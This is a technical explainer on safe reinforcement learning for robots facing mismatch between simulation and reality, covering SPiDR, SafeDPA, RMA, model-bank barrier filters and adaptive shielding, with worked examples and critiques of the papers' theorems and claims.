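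General bounds on constraint violation are of little use for dynamics outside the set. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and every possible transition function is within total variation distance $c$ of one in the set, the discounted cost can exceed the limit by up to $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $9{,}900\,c$, which exceeds the maximum possible cost of 100 when $c$ is just above 0.01. In a deterministic system, any change in the next state makes $c$ equal to 1.

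Enlarging the set lowers the reward, and eventually there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. In the machine example, the worst-case reward is 1.73 if requests for a pause work at least 25% of the time. If they may work as little as 15% of the time, the controller has to request pauses more often, and the worst-case reward drops to 1.58. If they may work as little as 10% of the time, even constant requests cannot keep the heat within the limit.

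## SPiDR, which tightens the constraint where simulators disagree

Robust methods have to find the worst dynamics in a set at every policy update, which is hard for a walking robot with dozens of state variables. Roboticists mostly use domain randomization instead, because it needs only many copies of an ordinary simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps that training procedure and changes only the cost, adding a penalty to an action when simulators with different parameters predict different outcomes for it. The name stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", where sim-to-real means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a real machine.

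### Domain randomization with a cost limit

The designer first chooses which physical parameters to vary, such as friction, mass or motor strength, and a probability distribution $P_\Phi$ for their values. Training then runs many simulators in parallel, often thousands, each with its own random draw $\phi$. The same policy controls all of them, and the learning algorithm pools their data to update it. With a cost limit, the problem is

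$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi, T_\phi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J_C(\pi, T_\phi)\big] \le d,$$

where $T_\phi$ is the dynamics of the simulator with parameters $\phi$. The distribution is the designer's guess about the real system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* studies an alternative for designers who already have recordings from the real system, which is to fit the distribution to those data before training.

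A policy that solves this problem can still exceed the limit on the real system. One reason is that the constraint applies only to the average. Suppose the designer of the braking car widens the training range from 0.5–0.9 to 0.3–0.9, so that it includes the road with $\mu = 0.3$. A 10% limit on collisions lets the policy collide on roads with $\mu$ below 0.36, so the car brakes 56.6 m from the obstacle. At $\mu = 0.3$ it still collides every time, at 8.2 m/s.

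The other reason is that the real system may behave like none of the simulators. In a small example, As and colleagues show that even a slight mismatch can be enough to violate the constraint. An agent chooses once between two actions. Each can lead either to a state that earns 1 unit of reward and incurs 1 unit of cost at every later step, or to a state with neither. Suppose the first action leads to the costly state 55% of the time in every simulator and the second 50% of the time, but both probabilities are 5 percentage points higher in reality. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the costly state has a discounted cost of 99. If the limit is 54.45, the first action meets it exactly in simulation, and training picks that action because it earns more reward. Its expected cost in the real system is 59.4, which exceeds the limit.

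### From simulated cost to real cost

SPiDR relies on a bound on how much the real cost can exceed the simulated cost. Let $T_*$ be the real dynamics and $V_*(s)$ the expected discounted future cost of running the policy on the real system from state $s$.

First take a single simulator. Imagine running the policy there for $t$ steps and then switching to the real system. Switching one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one and changes nothing else. Adding up the changes for every possible switching time gives the whole difference between real and simulated cost:

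$$J_C(\pi,T_*) - J_C(\pi,T_\phi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_*}V_*(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_\phi}V_*(s')\Big)\Big].$$

The outer expectation is over the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ that the policy produces in the simulator. The inner expectations are over the next state $s'$ that follows $s_t$ and $a_t$ under the real or the simulated dynamics.

If we assume that $V_*$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two states, then the difference inside the sum is at most $L\,W_\phi(s_t,a_t)$. Here $W_\phi(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the simulated and real next states, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If both systems are deterministic, it is the distance between the two next states.

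Averaging over the simulators gives the bound:

$$J_C(\pi,T_*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[J_C(\pi,T_\phi)\big] + \gamma L\, \mathbb{E}_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, W_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 2$ and the mismatch is 0.01 at every step, the second term is about 2. A policy with a cost limit of 25 then has to keep its simulated cost below about 23.

The mismatch affects the bound only in states that the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can lower the bound by avoiding actions whose outcomes the simulators predict badly. The Wasserstein distance also suits hidden parameters better than the total variation distance used in the robust bounds, because it stays small when a slightly different friction leads to a slightly different speed.

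The weak point is $L$, because no finite $L$ exists if a collision has a cost of 1. A tiny change in speed at the edge of the braking car's recoverable set turns a safe stop into a collision, so the cost jumps. A cost that grows with the impact energy avoids that jump.

To train with the bound, As and colleagues move the second term into the cost of each step. By the derivation above, adding $\gamma L \max_\phi W_\phi(s,a)$ would be enough. The paper instead adds $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest mismatch, which is 100 times as much at $\gamma = 0.99$, because it applies a factor meant for the whole discounted sum to every step. The paper's theorem still holds with the larger penalty. Any policy that meets the limit on average over the simulators, with the penalty included, also meets it on the real system. The extra factor doesn't affect the experiments, where As and colleagues set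 the strength of the penalty by hand.

### Disagreement in place of the unknown mismatch

Nobody can compute $W_\phi$ without knowing the real dynamics. SPiDR therefore replaces it with the disagreement among simulators. It takes $n$ simulators with randomly drawn parameters, gives all of them the same state and action, and compares the next states $s_1,\dots,s_n$:

$$D(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}).$$

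Here $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, such as a speed or a joint angle. The cost in training becomes $C(s,a) + k\,D(s,a)$, where the designer chooses the strength $k$. (The paper writes $\lambda$ for $k$, but here $\lambda$ is the Lagrangian price on cost.)

One assumption links these simulators to the real system. Let $\bar T$ be the mixture of all the simulators, which first draws $\phi$ at random and then draws the next state from $T_\phi$. The KL divergence from $\bar T$ must be at most $\varepsilon$ for the real dynamics and for every simulator:

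$$\mathrm{KL}(T_*, \bar T) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \max_\phi \mathrm{KL}(T_\phi, \bar T) \le \varepsilon.$$

As and colleagues also assume that the state space is bounded and that the predicted next states never coincide completely. They then prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_\phi W_\phi(s,a) \;\le\; c_1 D(s,a) + c_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{c_3/n} + c_4/n$$

for some constants $c_1$ to $c_4$. Using more simulators shrinks the last two terms but not the second, which is the part of the mismatch that disagreement does not reveal. A large enough $k$ can cover it, because $D$ never falls to zero under these assumptions, but the right value depends on $\varepsilon$, and measuring $\varepsilon$ takes data from the real system.

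The KL divergence causes the same problem here as it did for the robust methods. If noise-free simulators cover friction from 0.5 to 0.9, the assumption fails for every finite $\varepsilon$ on a road with $\mu = 0.3$. In their conference slides, As and colleagues make the weaker claim that ensemble disagreement is "a good heuristic".

### One step of training

Each training step works as follows.

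1. The policy observes the state of one simulator and picks an action.
2. That simulator returns the next state, the reward and the ordinary cost.
3. The $n$ comparison simulators each take one step from the same state with the same action.
4. SPiDR computes $D$ from their next states and adds $k\,D$ to the cost.
5. The episode continues from the next state in step 2, and SPiDR discards the others.

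An ordinary safe learning method then trains on the recorded rewards and raised costs. For this step, As and colleagues used three methods: CRPO, a Lagrangian method and the algorithm from *Saute RL*.

In an example with invented numbers, the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, and three comparison simulators allow maximum decelerations of 5, 7 and 9 m/s². Each step lasts half a second, and $k = 0.5$. The simulators disagree about both speed and distance to the obstacle, but mostly about speed.

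| Requested deceleration | Next speeds in the three simulators | Disagreement $D$ | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | 17.5, 16.5, 15.5 m/s | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 7 m/s² | 17.5, 16.5, 16.5 m/s | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 5 m/s² | 17.5, 17.5, 17.5 m/s | 0 | 0 |

Nothing has hit the obstacle, so the ordinary cost is zero in every row. But the added cost from three steps of the hardest braking would exceed a limit of 1 per episode. The policy can avoid the added cost by never commanding more than 5 m/s², which means it must start braking at least 40 m from the obstacle. It would then stop in all three simulators, even though the constraint still limits only an average.

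Because $D$ is a sum of variances, it depends on the units. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the distance terms by 10,000. $D$ also grows with the square of the differences between simulators, so halving those differences cuts the penalty to a quarter, although the bound falls only by half.

### Six simulated tasks

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on four tasks from the Real-World RL suite, one from Safety Gym and a simulated race car. Each test changed something that had been fixed in training, which is the harshest of the three kinds of unseen shift. A motor's "gear" sets how much force a command produces.

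| Task | Varied in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Motor gear | Pole length |
| Walker | Motor gear | Torso length |
| Humanoid | Hip gears | Knee gear, friction |
| Quadruped | Leg lift and extension gears | Yaw gear, friction, torso density |
| Point robot among hazards | Motor gears | Damping, mass |
| Race car | Throttle, among others | Tyre forces, motor dynamics |

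The size of the changes varied a lot. The friction coefficient fell by up to 0.95 for the quadruped but changed by at most 0.05 for the humanoid. For the race car, the test used different equations, since the training model ignored the interaction between tyres and ground.

With five random seeds per task, SPiDR kept the average test cost within the limit on all six tasks. Plain domain randomization and training on a single nominal simulator both exceeded the limit on all six. The fourth method, RAMU by Queeney and Benosman, trains in one simulator but gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future reward and cost. It performed about as well as SPiDR on the four Real-World RL tasks but exceeded the limit on the race car.

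The loss of reward is harder to quantify because As and colleagues present it in charts, without a table. They describe SPiDR's reward as competitive with the best possible under the test dynamics on the humanoid, quadruped, walker and race car. They don't make this claim for the cart-pole or the point robot.

They also checked whether the penalty was large enough. In all six tasks, the added cost exceeded the difference between test and training cost, though only barely for the humanoid. This is good evidence that the penalty covered these shifts, but it doesn't show that the same $k$ would cover others.

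On the walker, quadruped and humanoid, eight or more comparison simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit. With only one, the variance is zero and SPiDR reduces to plain domain randomization. Using up to 32 made training only slightly longer. Training took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

On the simulated race car, plain domain randomization without the penalty still broke the limit when the training range was widened. As and colleagues extended the range of the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can go, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

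### Two real robots

The first robot was a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal while avoiding tyres. Its cost was the car's kinetic energy whenever it touched a tyre, so harder crashes had a higher cost, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. The second was the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its cost was 1 for each step in which a joint was in the outer 25% of its range, where the legs can hit each other. As and colleagues trained five policies per method in simulation, then ran each policy for five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

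SPiDR stayed within the limit on both robots. Domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it on the real machines. In the first version of the paper, As and colleagues reported that its real-world cost was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the car and 26.1 times on the Go1. Because SPiDR's cost was below the limit, domain randomization exceeded the limit by smaller factors than these.

Despite its extra caution, SPiDR earned more reward on the car than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, As and colleagues judged from videos that walking was not noticeably worse. They got the same safety result after replacing the learning algorithm with PPO.

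SPiDR also completed every Go1 trial without a fall, while RAMU followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This comparison is weak evidence of the penalty's effect, because RAMU trained without domain randomization. As and colleagues think the lack of randomization is probably why RAMU failed, and they suggest combining the two methods.

A more informative baseline used domain randomization and a lower cost limit, but no penalty. Lowering the limit to 7.5 or 0 reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the original limit. As and colleagues argue that a lower limit imposes the same caution everywhere, including where the simulators are accurate. However, the run with a limit of 0 never learned to meet that limit in simulation. It therefore shows that such a strict limit is hard to train with, but not whether a policy that met it would have been safe on the real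 car.

### When every simulator makes the same mistake

SPiDR can only penalize effects on which its simulators disagree. In the invented braking example, a request to brake at 5 m/s² adds no penalty, because the car can brake that hard in all three simulators. It cannot on a road with $\mu = 0.3$, so a car that starts braking 40 m from the obstacle hits it at 12.8 m/s. A larger $k$ would not help, because $k$ multiplies the disagreement, which is zero here.

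As and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictions collapse to a single point, the variance "trivially underestimates any model mismatch". They rule this case out by assuming that the next states never completely coincide, and they defend the assumption as mild because real systems have process and sensor noise.

But adding the same noise to every simulator does not make up for a missing effect, because it makes $D$ positive everywhere without showing where the simulators are wrong. The paper's own two-action example illustrates this. Its simulators all have identical probabilities, so $D$ comes only from chance. With the two possible next states one unit apart, $D$ is 0.2475 for the action that breaks the real limit and 0.25 for the safe one. The penalty is therefore slightly higher for the safe action. In this example only $k = 19.8$ produces a safe policy. A smaller value leaves some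 violation, and a larger one leaves no policy that meets the limit.

SPiDR nevertheless met the limit in the test simulator and on the real race car, even though none of the car's training simulators modelled tyre forces. This may be because simulators disagree most in states where motion is sensitive to small errors of any kind. When As and colleagues mapped $D$ for the cart-pole, it was highest near the upright position, where a small push decides which way the pole falls, and it generally grew with the size of the action. In eight snapshots from a run of the four-legged robot, $D$ was 0.66 when the robot stumbled, 0.86 when it flipped, and at most 0.20 in the other six. A policy that avoids such states drives more slowly and balances more carefully, which also protects against some errors that the simulators share.

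That protection depends on the unmodelled effect being dangerous in the same states as the modelled ones. For the race car, driving more slowly is safer under both. For the braking car, lower friction makes the gentle requests dangerous too, and this danger doesn't show up as disagreement between the simulators.

### How much caution to add

A large penalty can also make the task impossible. If a car first sees an obstacle at 30 m and is doing 20 m/s, it has to brake at 6.7 m/s² or more, a range in which the three simulators disagree. With a high enough $k$, the penalty for stopping would exceed the constraint's limit on its own. The policy would have to slow down before every bend, and if the task left no time for that, no policy would satisfy the constraint. The theorem assumes that at least one policy satisfies it. If none can, As and colleagues recommend improving the simulator or continuing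 to learn safely on the real system.

As and colleagues report the rewards from the six simulated tasks on their project page to address whether SPiDR might be "just safe" without solving the task. They also tested sensitivity to $k$ on a cart-pole balancing task, with several ranges of motor gear and values of $k$ from 0 to 0.95. At $k = 0.6$, the policy met the limit for every range but earned less reward. In a separate test with PPO, the policy broke the limit at $k = 0$ and met it at the higher settings with only a small loss of reward. However, the useful value of $k$ differs greatly between tasks. On the real race car, As and colleagues tried values from 45 to 65.

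The penalty also discourages test braking, since simulators disagree about the effect of an informative test brake. This does not harm the policies As and colleagues analyse, which have no memory and so could not use the information. They say their results extend to policies with memory, but there the penalty would make it harder to infer the parameters during operation.

For the real robots, SPiDR sets $k$ in three stages. The first measures the typical size of $D$ in simulation. The second picks a range of $k$ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The third starts on the robot with the largest value and lowers it until the real cost closely matches the limit. The first deployment is zero-shot, and it is safe if the initial $k$ is large enough. Later deployments are not strictly zero-shot, because they use results from real trials to choose $k$. Tuning also gives up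 the remaining safety margin for more reward, so a car tuned this way on one floor would have little protection on a more slippery one.

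## SafeDPA, a small car that infers its conditions and filters its actions

The SPiDR policies have no memory, so they drive as cautiously on a good floor as on a slippery one. A controller that estimates its current dynamics can be cautious only when it needs to be. Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) combine such an estimate with a safety filter in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. Their system, SafeDPA, steers a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled (RC) car around an obstacle, sometimes while the car drags a box or a chair that was not in its training.

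### An idea from walking robots

SafeDPA's method for inferring the conditions comes from earlier work on locomotion. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in a simulator, where the hidden parameters are known. They described each simulated environment with 17 numbers, including the robot's load, the strength of its motors and the friction of the ground. A network called the encoder compressed these into 8 numbers, the encoding $z$, and the policy received $z$ along with the robot's state.

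Nobody can supply the 17 numbers on a real robot, so Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, the adaptation module, to reproduce $z$ from the last half second of states and actions. This can work because a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded movement by an amount that depends on the load, the motors and the ground.

Kumar and colleagues trained the module on histories recorded while the simulated robot walked using the module's own estimates of the encoding $z$, which were poor at first. They paired each history with the true $z$. If the robot had walked using the true $z$, the histories would have contained only smooth walking, and the module would have learned nothing about stumbles.

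In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 76.2% when it received the true encoding. A policy trained with domain randomization and no adaptation succeeded in 62.4%, and estimating the 17 numbers directly gave 56.5%. RMA has no separate safety constraint, and nothing checks the policy's actions before the robot carries them out.

### The four phases of SafeDPA

SafeDPA adds a learned model of the dynamics, which the filter needs for its predictions. The model has the form

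$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, z) + G(s_t, z)\,a_t,$$

where $F$ is what happens without any action and $G$ determines the effect of the action. Such dynamics are called control-affine, and doubling the action doubles its effect.

In the first phase, an agent acts at random in the simulator while the hidden parameters change at every step. Xiao and colleagues train the encoder, $F$ and $G$ together to predict the next state. They then freeze the encoder and train a policy that receives $z$, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes reward. The policy has no cost limit, because the filter is meant to enforce safety.

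RMA trains its encoder together with the policy. Xiao and colleagues tried that too, but the resulting encoding did not contain enough information to predict the dynamics accurately. The cart-pole task of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris suggests a reason, because a policy for that task can ignore the pole's mass and length, but a filter needs them to predict the next state.

The second phase trains the adaptation module in the simulator, much as in RMA. For the third, Xiao and colleagues drove the real car in circles on open floor, with nothing attached, and collected about 20,000 steps, 0.1% as much data as in simulation. At the car's 20 steps per second, that is about 17 minutes of driving. They used these data to adjust $F$, $G$ and the adaptation module to predict the real car's next state better, and did not change the policy.

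As the car drives in the last phase, every 0.05 seconds the adaptation module computes an estimate $\hat z$ from recent history, the policy proposes a target speed and steering angle, and the filter changes them if necessary. A motion-capture system supplies the car's position. The box and chair tests are zero-shot, but the system had already trained on data from the real car.

### A control barrier function

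The filter relies on a control barrier function $h$, which assigns a number to every state. States with $h \ge 0$ must all be safe, and $h$ falls toward zero as the system nears the edge of this set. In discrete time, the filter requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, $h$ can lose at most half its value in one step. After $t$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\eta)^t h(s_0)$, so it never becomes negative if it started positive. A larger $\eta$ lets the system approach the edge faster, and with $\eta$ near 1 it can almost reach the edge in a single step.

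Each state with $h \ge 0$ must have at least one available action that meets the condition, which makes the set of these states controlled invariant, like the recoverable set of the braking car. Distance to an obstacle doesn't work as $h$ for a fast car, because no action can prevent a collision from one metre away at 20 m/s. The recoverable set depends on friction, but SafeDPA's $h$ doesn't change with the conditions the module infers, so the designer has to find one $h$ that works under every condition the car might meet.

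Xiao and colleagues use functions of the form $h(s) = p^\top s + q$, which keep the calculation simple. The filter then solves

$$\min_{a}\; \|a - a_\pi\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top\big(F(s,\hat z) + G(s,\hat z)\,a\big) + q \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(s) + m,$$

where $a_\pi$ is the policy's choice and $m$ is a margin for errors. The action must also be one the car can carry out. If $a_\pi$ already meets the condition, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the closest action that does. The condition is linear in $a$, so it can be written as $w^\top a \ge b$. If the car's own limits don't get in the way, the answer is

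$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_\pi + \max\big(0,\; b - w^\top a_\pi\big)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

### One step toward a wall

Suppose a toy robot is 0.20 m from a wall, and its only state is that distance, $x$. A command $a$ between −1 and 1 moves it $c\,a$ metres toward the wall in one step. The value of $c$ is 0.25 on a smooth floor, but friction reduces it to 0.10 on thick carpet. Let $h = x$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $m = 0$, so the robot must end the step at least 0.10 m from the wall. The policy outputs full speed, $a = 1$.

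| Actual floor | Inferred floor | Command after filtering | Distance after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Smooth | 0.4 | 0.10 m |
| Carpet | Carpet | 1 | 0.10 m |
| Carpet | Smooth | 0.4 | 0.16 m |
| Smooth | Carpet | 1 | Hits the wall |

In the last row, the filter computes $0.20 - 0.10 = 0.10$ and lets the command through. But the robot needs 0.25 m for that move, 5 cm more than it has. The opposite mistake, in the third row, only makes the robot slower.

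Mistaking one floor for the other changes the predicted distance by up to 0.15 m, so a margin of $m = 0.15$ can prevent the collision. When the inferred floor is carpet, the condition becomes $0.20 - 0.10a \ge 0.25$, and the robot backs away at half speed. But while the estimate stays at carpet, the filter blocks every forward command within 0.30 m of the wall. Closer than 0.10 m, even full reverse fails the condition, so the filter has no solution.

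### The theorem and its conditions

Xiao and colleagues prove that the car stays in the safe set if the margin is large enough. They assume that the errors in $F$, $G$ and $\hat z$ stay below fixed bounds $\epsilon_F$, $\epsilon_G$ and $\epsilon_z$ for every state, action and environment. They also assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, so that a small error in the encoding causes only a limited error in the prediction. If $A$ is the size of the largest action, and $L_F$ and $L_G$ limit how strongly the learned $F$ and $G$ respond to the encoding, a sufficient margin is

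$$m \;\ge\; \|p\|_\infty\,\big[\epsilon_F + \epsilon_G A + \epsilon_z\,(L_F + L_G A)\big],$$

where $\|p\|_\infty$ is the largest component of $p$, ignoring its sign.

The version printed in the paper has two mistakes. It multiplies the errors in $F$ and $G$ by the sum of the components of $p$, which is zero for $p = (1, -1)$, so there would be no margin for those errors. The theorem also subtracts the margin from the right-hand side of the condition, although the filter correctly adds it. In the wall example, subtracting 0.15 would permit every command. Both mistakes are easy to fix, and the argument behind the theorem is sound.

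The theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy. A designer can measure a network's error on recorded data, but not for every state and environment. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating the error margin from the fine-tuning data and acknowledge that exact bounds are difficult to find. Those data come from a car with nothing attached, so they contain no evidence about the model's error when the car is dragging a chair. The theorem also requires the filter to find a permitted action at every step.

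### Pendulum and Safety Gym

The first tests used a simulated inverted pendulum in wind of fixed strength, blowing from any direction. The pendulum had to stay within 45° of upright. To test the filter alone, Xiao and colleagues replaced the policy with random actions. They compared SafeDPA with four filters whose dynamics models were each based on a single wind direction, and with a fifth whose model was based on all directions but did not adapt. SafeDPA had no violations in any wind direction, while the other filters were reliable only in some.

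In a second task, the pendulum started just below a hazard and had to swing up the long way round to avoid it. SafeDPA succeeded every time without a violation. RMA kept entering the hazard, and versions of RMA trained with a penalty for violations were either still unsafe or too cautious to do the task.

On Safety Gym, a point robot had to reach a target among hazards while an outside force pushed it in a direction it could not observe. SafeDPA had a safety rate of 97.5%, which would have been 100% if the theorem's conditions had held throughout. Two ordinary algorithms without constraints reached the target slightly more often but were often unsafe. CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag each did well on either safety or the task, but not both.

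These simulated tests varied the direction of a force, as training did. They show that the module can distinguish known kinds of disturbance, which is easier than coping with a new kind.

### The real car and the 300% claim

The car's simulator modeled every disturbance as a random drag force. In the real tests, the car had to reach a goal without touching an obstacle, which was in the same place as in simulation. The main baseline was RMA with a penalty for collisions. In the table, the first number is the safety rate and the second is the success rate. A run with a collision can evidently still count as a success.

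| Attached to the car | SafeDPA | SafeDPA without fine-tuning | RMA with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75%, 100% | 34%, 100% | 25%, 100% |
| Box | 90%, 100% | 70%, 80% | 50%, 100% |
| Chair | 100%, 80% | 45%, 100% | 25%, 100% |
| Average safety rate | 88% | 50% | 33% |

Xiao and colleagues claim "a 300% increase in safety rate" under unseen disturbances in their abstract, and they kept the claim in the conference version. Only the chair result matches this figure, with the safety rate rising from 25% to 100%. For the box, the increase is 80%. The average safety rate rises by about 153% over the two unseen disturbances and by 165% over all three conditions. In the body of the paper, they say that SafeDPA is three times as safe on average. This is roughly right, since the average over all three conditions is 2.65 times as high, but three times as safe would be an increase of 200%.

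The paper doesn't report how many trials these percentages are based on. Most of the safety rates are consistent with 20 trials per condition, but a rate of 34% requires at least 29, even with rounding. Xiao and colleagues also list a test with a heavier chair but give no rates for it.

Much of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The filter and inference alone raised the average safety rate from 33% to 50%, and fine-tuning raised it to 88%. RMA was not fine-tuned on real data, so the headline comparison reflects both SafeDPA's fine-tuning and the other differences between the methods. On recorded drives, the fine-tuned model was about ten times as accurate as the original, which had overestimated how far the car would travel.

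SafeDPA was least safe with nothing attached, the only condition in its fine-tuning data. The version without fine-tuning was also least safe in that condition. One likely reason is that the unseen disturbances, a box or chair attached to the car, slowed it down and made collisions easier to avoid.

### What the recent past doesn't contain

An adaptation module can only use data from its window of history. When the car starts, that window holds almost no data, and after a sudden change it still contains data from the old conditions. Kumar and colleagues recorded this delay when a walking robot crossed an oily plastic sheet and the encoding changed only after the robot had begun to slip. The robot still crossed in 90% of runs because a walking robot can often recover from a slip, but a car braking in front of an obstacle may not have room to recover.

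Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover whatever conditions the robot will meet. Their simulated tests went only slightly outside the training range, for example to loads of 7 kg after training with up to 6 kg. Further outside that range, the module still outputs an encoding, and SafeDPA has no signal that the encoding is unreliable. A chair swinging behind the car exerts more than a simple drag force, but the module can only represent it with an encoding learned from drag forces.

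Finally, some parameters don't show up in safe driving, such as friction when the car only brakes gently. The adaptation module learns by minimizing squared error, so when several conditions fit the history equally well, it outputs roughly their average. Suppose the encoding is just the friction coefficient and training covers values from 0.3 to 0.9. After gentle braking alone, the estimate would be about 0.6. At 20 m/s, this gives a predicted stopping distance of 34.0 m, half the 68.0 m the car needs if the true value is 0.3. A filter is safer if it assumes the worst condition that fits the data rather than the average. The filter also blocks some of the more extreme actions that would have revealed differences in friction.

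A tyre at its limit also does not fit SafeDPA's control-affine model, in which a larger braking request always slows the car more. Xiao and colleagues leave systems that are not control-affine to future work.

### Keeping every model that fits

One way to address the averaging problem is to keep several candidate models at once, which *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) does without a learned encoding. The paper shares a co-author, John Dolan, with SafeDPA. The method starts from explicit equations of motion and prepares a bank of models that use different values of the unknown parameters. At each control step, every model predicts the state the sensors have just measured, and the method sums each model's errors over the last few steps. It keeps the best model and any other whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The filter then has to meet the barrier condition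 for all the models kept.

If the toy robot has been standing still, the carpet and smooth-floor models fit the data equally well, so the method keeps both and permits a command of at most 0.4, which is safe on either floor. With a tolerance of zero, the method uses a single best-fitting model, and with a very large tolerance it permits only commands that are safe under every model in the bank.

The theorem requires that some action is permitted at every step and that at least one retained model predicts a next barrier function value at least as pessimistic as the true one. If actions affect the barrier only after several steps, the theorem also requires that a change in conditions does not by itself make the situation unsafe. If the bank contains a sufficiently pessimistic model, a large enough tolerance always retains it, but the controller can't determine how large the tolerance must be.

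In simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flew between obstacles with an unknown load while the wind reversed without warning. The method reached the goal safely from all 26 starting points. Three adaptive filters did so from 62% to 88% of them, and their collisions all happened after no permitted action existed and the program applied the unfiltered command. With a robust filter, the quadrotor was always safe but never reached the goal, because it flew out of the arena. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, since its bank included the load as a parameter while the adaptive filters treated the load as an extra force. In separate runs, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.05 increased the typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm.

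AL-Sunni and colleagues' tests on real robots isolate the effect of adaptation better than the comparison of SafeDPA with RMA, because only the filter's model differed. In one test, a small Crazyflie quadrotor flew past an obstacle while a fan pushed it toward the obstacle. In eight repetitions, the adaptive filter never violated the constraint, while the same filter with a fixed model violated it in six. The bank held 250,000 models, and the window was only three steps, or 0.06 seconds. In another flight, a load swung from a rope, which the experimenters then cut. However, all the hardware tests used a tolerance of zero, so none tested the protection that comes from keeping several models.

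They also raced a small car on plastic and on rubber tyres, using the best-fitting model in a controller that plans 20 steps ahead. The car completed six laps on the slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber, while a controller with a fixed model crashed on both. The fixed model had been fitted to rubber tyres, so a change of tyres can't explain the crash on rubber.

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, instead learn the difference between expected and actual motion during flight. A neural network updates its estimate of this difference twice a second, and conformal prediction sets a margin from the network's recent errors, with more weight on the latest ones. The filter runs at 100 steps per second and becomes more cautious when the errors grow. This provides a way to set the margin $m$, which SafeDPA lacks, but it doesn't work at the very start, because with nearly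 equal weights a 90% bound is infinite until there are at least nine recorded errors. Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure eight around two obstacles, in a wind of 7.6 m/s.

The filter in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics and the barrier function together, but the paper still lists the friction limit and transfer to real hardware as open problems.

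## Adaptive shielding in Safety Gymnasium

SafeDPA requires the designer to find a barrier function that works under every condition and to choose a margin for prediction errors, both of which are hard. The adaptive shielding system of Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, needs no barrier function and computes the margin from its dynamics model's recent errors. An extra term in training steers the policy away from unsafe actions. The dynamics model, called a function encoder, adjusts to the current physics, and a shield uses its predictions to replace risky actions. The tests use simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym.

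### Steering the policy during training

The extra term is called safety-regularized optimization. Let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the expected future cost after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V_C(s)$ be its average over the actions the policy might choose. With a finite number of actions, the term is

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = -\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_C(s,a)}{V_C(s)},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The policy maximizes its usual reward value plus $\beta\, Q_{\text{safe}}$, where the designer chooses the weight $\beta$. The numerator is one of the terms that add up to $V_C$, so $Q_{\text{safe}}$ always lies between −1 and 0, whatever the scale of the costs. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues wanted this because the Lagrangian price $\lambda$ depends heavily on its learning rate. In their tests of RCPO and PPO-Lag, different rates gave very different results.

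The factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ can give a more dangerous action a smaller penalty because the policy rarely picks it. Suppose the policy picks one action 90% of the time, with a future cost of 1, and another 10% of the time, with a future cost of 5. Then $V_C$ is 1.4, and the term is −0.64 for the first action and −0.36 for the second. With these costs fixed, the term would push the policy toward the dangerous action until it picked it one time in six, where the two penalties are equal. An action with no future cost always gets a penalty of zero, so the term works as intended when such an action exists. According to the paper, the term is also meant to encourage actions the policy has seldom tried, which can work against safety when every action carries some risk.

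For robots, which choose from a continuous range of actions, the method averages over a small neighbourhood of the action. The pseudocode multiplies the cost by the policy's probability density at a few nearby actions. A density can be larger than 1, so the computed term can fall below −1.

The first of two theoretical results about the term is that adding it doesn't change which policy is best among those that never violate the constraint, because the term has the same value for all of them. This is correct, but it doesn't imply that training will find such a policy.

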